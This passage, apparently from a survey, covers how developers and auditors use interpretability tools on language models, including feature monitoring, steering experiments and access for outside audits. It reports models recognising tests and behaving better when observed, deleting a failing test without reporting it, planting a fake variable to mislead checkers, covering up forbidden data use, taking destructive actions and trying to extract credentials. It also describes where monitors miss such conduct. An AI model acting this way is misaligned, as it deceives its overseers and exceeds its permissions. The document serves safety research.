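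Strong agents may also need less help thinking of explanations. *Would this change your answer?* looked at four cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In one, the model had answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. Given only a description of each behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 named the cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, somebody had already noticed those behaviours. A tool that picks out a strange activation in thousands of ordinary conversations could still save an agent from guessing where to look. To test this, researchers could rerun AuditBench with a stronger agent and let it use the white-box tools on its own prompts.

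## How have developers and outside auditors used these tools in practice?

Developers have also used interpretability tools on models they were preparing to release, in which nobody had planted a behaviour, so the right answer was unknown. Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first of these to include tests based on a model's internals.

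### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the suspicion of being tested

The investigation began with Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies. As training went on, the model wrote more and more often that it seemed to be in a test. Models rarely do anything harmful after writing this, so good test results might overstate how well the model would behave in real use. Anthropic could have ignored the replies that mentioned a test, but this would have missed any cases where the model recognised a test without saying so.

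The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. For each of several sets of prompts, they ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. One set consisted of honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. The feature that rose most on these prompts responds to fake or suspicious content. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also rose sharply on one or more of the sets. The features' average activation hardly changed on ordinary documents.

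The researchers still had to read the rankings with a question in mind, because the top ten features for the honeypots also included ones for word fragments, colons in a data format and JavaScript code. They picked the four features that fitted their suspicion and added six others they had found less systematically. They also made four vectors by subtracting the activations on one short text from those on another. For example, they subtracted the activations on a statement that a scenario is real from those on a statement that it is fictional.

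They then suppressed these features and vectors one at a time while the model responded to 100 honeypots.

| Model | Replies that mention a test | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 80% | 0% |
| With a test-related feature or vector suppressed | Fewer in every case | Between 0% and 8–9% |
| With a random feature suppressed | Somewhat fewer | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model | – | About 11% |

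The researchers tried ten random features, and none of the roughly 1,000 replies contained a misaligned action. This is good evidence that disturbing the model did not alone cause the increase. The control is weaker for the four vectors because the random features matched the other features' strength but not the vectors'.

The effect also depended on the type of scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression produced one or a few misaligned actions where there had been none. In scenarios about financial crime, where the model had mentioned a test only 10% of the time, suppression produced no misaligned actions.

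Anthropic acknowledges that a vector might combine recognition of a test with good behaviour, in which case suppressing it would directly make the model behave worse. In one steered reply, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which might mean that the steering had damaged its reasoning. The features also predicted behaviour poorly without steering: in 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model, their activity only weakly distinguished good behaviour from bad.

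Examining the model's internals confirmed a suspicion its replies had already raised, that it recognized tests. Goodfire's amplification method, which needs only output scores, also supported this by making the model mention tests more often and earlier. The steering experiments estimated how much this recognition mattered, which the original test scores could not show. Anthropic released the model, called for more realistic tests and recommended that white-box audits become a standard part of safety testing before release.

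### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 added activation oracles and attribution graphs to the tools. Two months later, in April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a system for monitoring features throughout the later stages of training. Anthropic gave this model only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. The monitoring had five steps:

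1. List concepts in advance, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and use contrasting prompts to find features for each.
2. Sample transcripts from training and record each feature's strongest activation in each transcript.
3. Flag a transcript if that activation would fall in the top 1% of a comparison set.
4. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts and discard groups where a feature was active for a dull reason, such as the model reading about deception.
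5. Have people read the most worrying transcripts.

Using the strongest activation catches brief signals but also creates many false alarms. If the system watched 50 features and they activated independently, it would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts, so it relies heavily on the filtering in the fourth step. The list of concepts limits what the system can find, although the researchers added features they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts.

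In one case, a "strategic manipulation" feature drew attention to a transcript in which the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria and found them. In another, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while it did this. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions in general.

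Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the system had found, but never trained the model directly on the feature activations. That seems wise, since a model might otherwise learn to misbehave without activating the features. Both cases show that features can lead an investigator to a problem, but not that looking at the model's internals was necessary, because the actions were visible in the transcripts and Anthropic doesn't report comparing the system with a monitor that reads only text. The company used the same procedure for Claude Opus 4.7.

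### Why the model took destructive actions

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions to get past obstacles, such as deleting files without being asked or overwriting another programmer's work. The researchers already knew about this behaviour, so they used the model's internals to look for its cause. They took transcripts of staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, cut each one just before the destructive action, and had the model continue from there many times. They repeated this while strengthening or suppressing vectors for emotions and personality traits, as well as selected features.

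Steering the model with vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did vectors for traits such as caution and perfectionism. Even without steering, the positive emotion vectors were more active before a destructive action than before a harmless pause to think.

This is the card's clearest case of a model's internals revealing something that people probably would not have guessed from its behaviour. It is also evidence against choosing components by how alarming their descriptions sound, since few auditors would treat "relaxed" as a warning sign.

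The finding was less useful for tracing the behaviour back to training. The researchers could not attribute the changes in behaviour to particular internal representations, partly because a feature's effect often changed during training. A simple text search sometimes worked better, finding training examples that contained the same commands or phrases. Anthropic believes that the final version takes destructive actions much less often, but does not attribute this to the steering experiments.

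In one experiment, the model lacked the credentials to sign a software change and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Suppressing a feature for unsafe and risky code stopped this because the model no longer considered the idea, while strengthening the feature also stopped it because the model refused to continue. Strengthening some other features moderately made misconduct more common, but strengthening them further made it rarer. An auditor who steers each candidate feature at only one strength and keeps those that make behaviour worse could therefore discard an important feature.

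### Reasoning the model did not write down

A monitor that reads only text has the most trouble when the model never writes down its reasons. Anthropic looked for such unwritten reasons with an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in prose, as a natural language autoencoder does. In one training task, the model had to avoid macros (small automated scripts). It used one anyway and added a variable with no function, called "No_macro_used" and set to "True". The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a signal to potential checkers and a trick to mislead them, although the model had written nothing about being graded.

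In another task, the model had to make five tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't report the deletion. The descriptions mentioned grading at about 10% of the tokens, including a worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The sparse autoencoder showed no feature for awareness of a grader, and Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder's dictionary was too small to have learned one. A system that monitored only features would have missed this possible motive.

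A person could have caught both tricks by reading the transcripts, so the verbalizer only added an explanation. Anthropic did not test whether thinking about a grader affected what the model did, and it warns that the verbalizer can invent details. The prompt in the second task mentioned a reward for passing the tests, so it would not be surprising if the activations represented grading.

In a third case, the model's internals helped distinguish an accident from a deliberate act. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task. It submitted that answer and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an honest mistake, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The absence of worrying features is weak evidence, because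 the dictionary may have lacked a relevant feature, as it did for graders. The transcript came from an earlier version of the model, and Anthropic had not seen such a cover-up in the final one.

The verbalizer also gave an estimate of how often the model suspected a test without saying so. In automated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of suspicion, usually unmentioned in the text, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary coding work, 0.3% of about 2,700 turns showed such signs. This low rate suggests that false alarms are uncommon, though Anthropic notes that they might be more common in real situations with higher stakes. A second detector, based on contrasting prompts, agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

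Suppressing the model's recognition of tests again made it behave somewhat worse, mainly because it cooperated more with misuse. It still behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering.

Examining a model before release can't establish how it will behave later. In June, Anthropic (2026) assessed the alignment risk of its next models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the assessment of Fable 5 in July and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. By the time of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported greater uncertainty because of recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

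### OpenAI's search for the causes of bad answers

OpenAI had found its persona features by comparing a model before and after bad training. In a later study, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out two weaknesses in that approach. It requires a suitable second model, and the features that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Their alternative needs only one model and some prompts to which it sometimes replies well and sometimes badly. For each feature and each token of the prompt, they calculate

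attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss. The loss is lower when the model assigns the reply a higher probability. If a is 2 above average in the feature's direction and the gradient in that direction is −0.2, the attribution is 0.4. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the reply's probability, returning the feature to its average would make the reply about a third less likely.

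They average this over the prompt and subtract the result for a good reply from the result for a bad one. Both replies follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical and only the gradients differ. The difference between the two averages estimates how much each feature favoured the bad reply over the good one.

The researchers tried this on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of replies, and on one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. They typically use a dictionary of two million features. In each case they kept the 100 highest-scoring features and tested them by steering. More of these features changed the behaviour than of the 100 whose activations differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one.

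The same feature ranked first in both cases. Strengthening it in a well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, more than any other feature tested. It activates most strongly on political argument and promotes words such as "outrage" and "screaming", so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature. An auditor searching the descriptions for flattery would almost certainly have missed it.

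Here the researchers used attribution to find a cause that neither the behaviour nor the feature's description suggested. But they already knew about both behaviours and had sorted the replies into good and bad, so the method is better suited to explaining a failure than to discovering one. Like attribution patching, the formula can also fail under saturation.

### Google DeepMind's case for simpler methods

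In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends judging research by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for the real goal of making advanced AI safe. It also recommends that researchers first try prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and design a new method only when these have failed. The team still considers curiosity-driven research worthwhile if it has a time limit and ends with a proxy task.

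Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses the Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigation as an example of simple steering doing better than more complex methods. The details of the investigation only partly support this. In the longer conversations that Anthropic tested, two directions stood out because suppressing either one caused several kinds of bad behaviour. One was a vector made from a single pair of sentences, which needs no autoencoder, and the other was the autoencoder's feature for fake or suspicious content. The simple method would have been enough to show the effect, but it requires someone to think of the right pair of sentences, whereas the autoencoder's candidate was found by ranking features.

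*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply on LessWrong, broadly agrees with the team but objects that the proposal never explains how researchers would notice that a proxy task no longer measured progress toward the real goal. Auditing already has this problem, since finding planted behaviours is a proxy for finding real ones.

### What an outside auditor needs

In all the examinations of Claude and OpenAI's models described above, the companies' own staff did the work. An outside auditor could repeat them only with the right kind of access, which depends on the tool.

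| Tool | Access required |
|---|---|
| Comparing the output scores of two models | Scores for possible next tokens from both |
| Logit lens | Activations and the model's final scoring matrix |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Activations from one layer and a dictionary trained on it |
| Steering and activation patching | A way to change activations while the model runs |
| Attribution patching and RelP | Activations and gradients |
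| OpenAI's feature attribution | Activations, gradients and a dictionary |
| Activation oracles and verbalizers | Activations and a second model trained to read them |
| Training a model to reveal hidden abilities | Weights, or a service that trains the model on request |

An auditor who has the weights can obtain everything else, given enough time and computing power. But auditors ran short of time in the sandbagging game, and even running a large model can take more than one processor. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.3 70B occupies about 140 gigabytes, too much for a single 80-gigabyte processor.

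For open-weight models, Neuronpedia's ready-made dictionaries remove some of these obstacles, and NNsight, a programming library, lets researchers read and change activations with their own code. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) looked for features that had become more active in misaligned versions of Llama and Qwen models. The researchers stopped when they learned of OpenAI's similar work, but released their dictionaries, which Neuronpedia now hosts. Anyone can therefore check their features, but only OpenAI can examine the persona features in GPT-4o in the same way.

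Customers of a closed model usually receive only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Outside groups can test the model's behaviour independently this way, but they also need its activations to check Anthropic's claims about guilt features or the model's unspoken thoughts about a grader.

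A developer could grant some of this access without handing over the weights, either by running the auditor's prompts and returning the active features or by letting the auditor steer the model through a restricted interface. The auditor would then depend on the developer's dictionary, which in Mythos Preview's case lacked a feature for graders. Returning raw activations would avoid that problem and need not require enormous files. For a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, one layer's residual stream takes up about 16 kilobytes per token, or 16 gigabytes for a million tokens.

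Access also matters to companies that buy AI systems. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025) explores interpretability for financial uses such as regulatory compliance, trading and investment advice. Tatsat and Shater, who work in quantitative analytics at the bank Barclays, used sparse autoencoders to look inside language models. Shater has said that one aim was to help banks validate the models they use, which they now do mostly by testing behaviour. Because the industry relies largely on closed models from vendors, the researchers want banks to move to open-weight models that they can inspect. Tatsat was still making the case for interpretability in finance at a talk in April 2026 (Bochman, 2026, *Beyond the black box*). This shows that a regulated industry wants the tools, but it does not yet show that they have caught a problem at a bank.

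### The audits required in Illinois

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor of Illinois signed on 6 July 2026, requires each large developer of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, with its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks.

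According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must have access to all necessary materials and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the standard as what is "reasonably necessary". Neither phrase makes clear whether an auditor can demand weights or activations. Much may depend on what each company has promised in its framework. If a company has committed to monitoring features during training, an auditor has a reason to ask for evidence, though the company's records might be enough. An auditor has little basis for asking to look inside the model if the framework mentions only behavioural tests.

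The public may not learn much about what the auditors saw. Developers can redact the published reports, and DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the full versions. Developers must keep the full versions until five years after they stop deploying the model. No other US law yet requires independent audits of AI developers. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the final law during negotiations.
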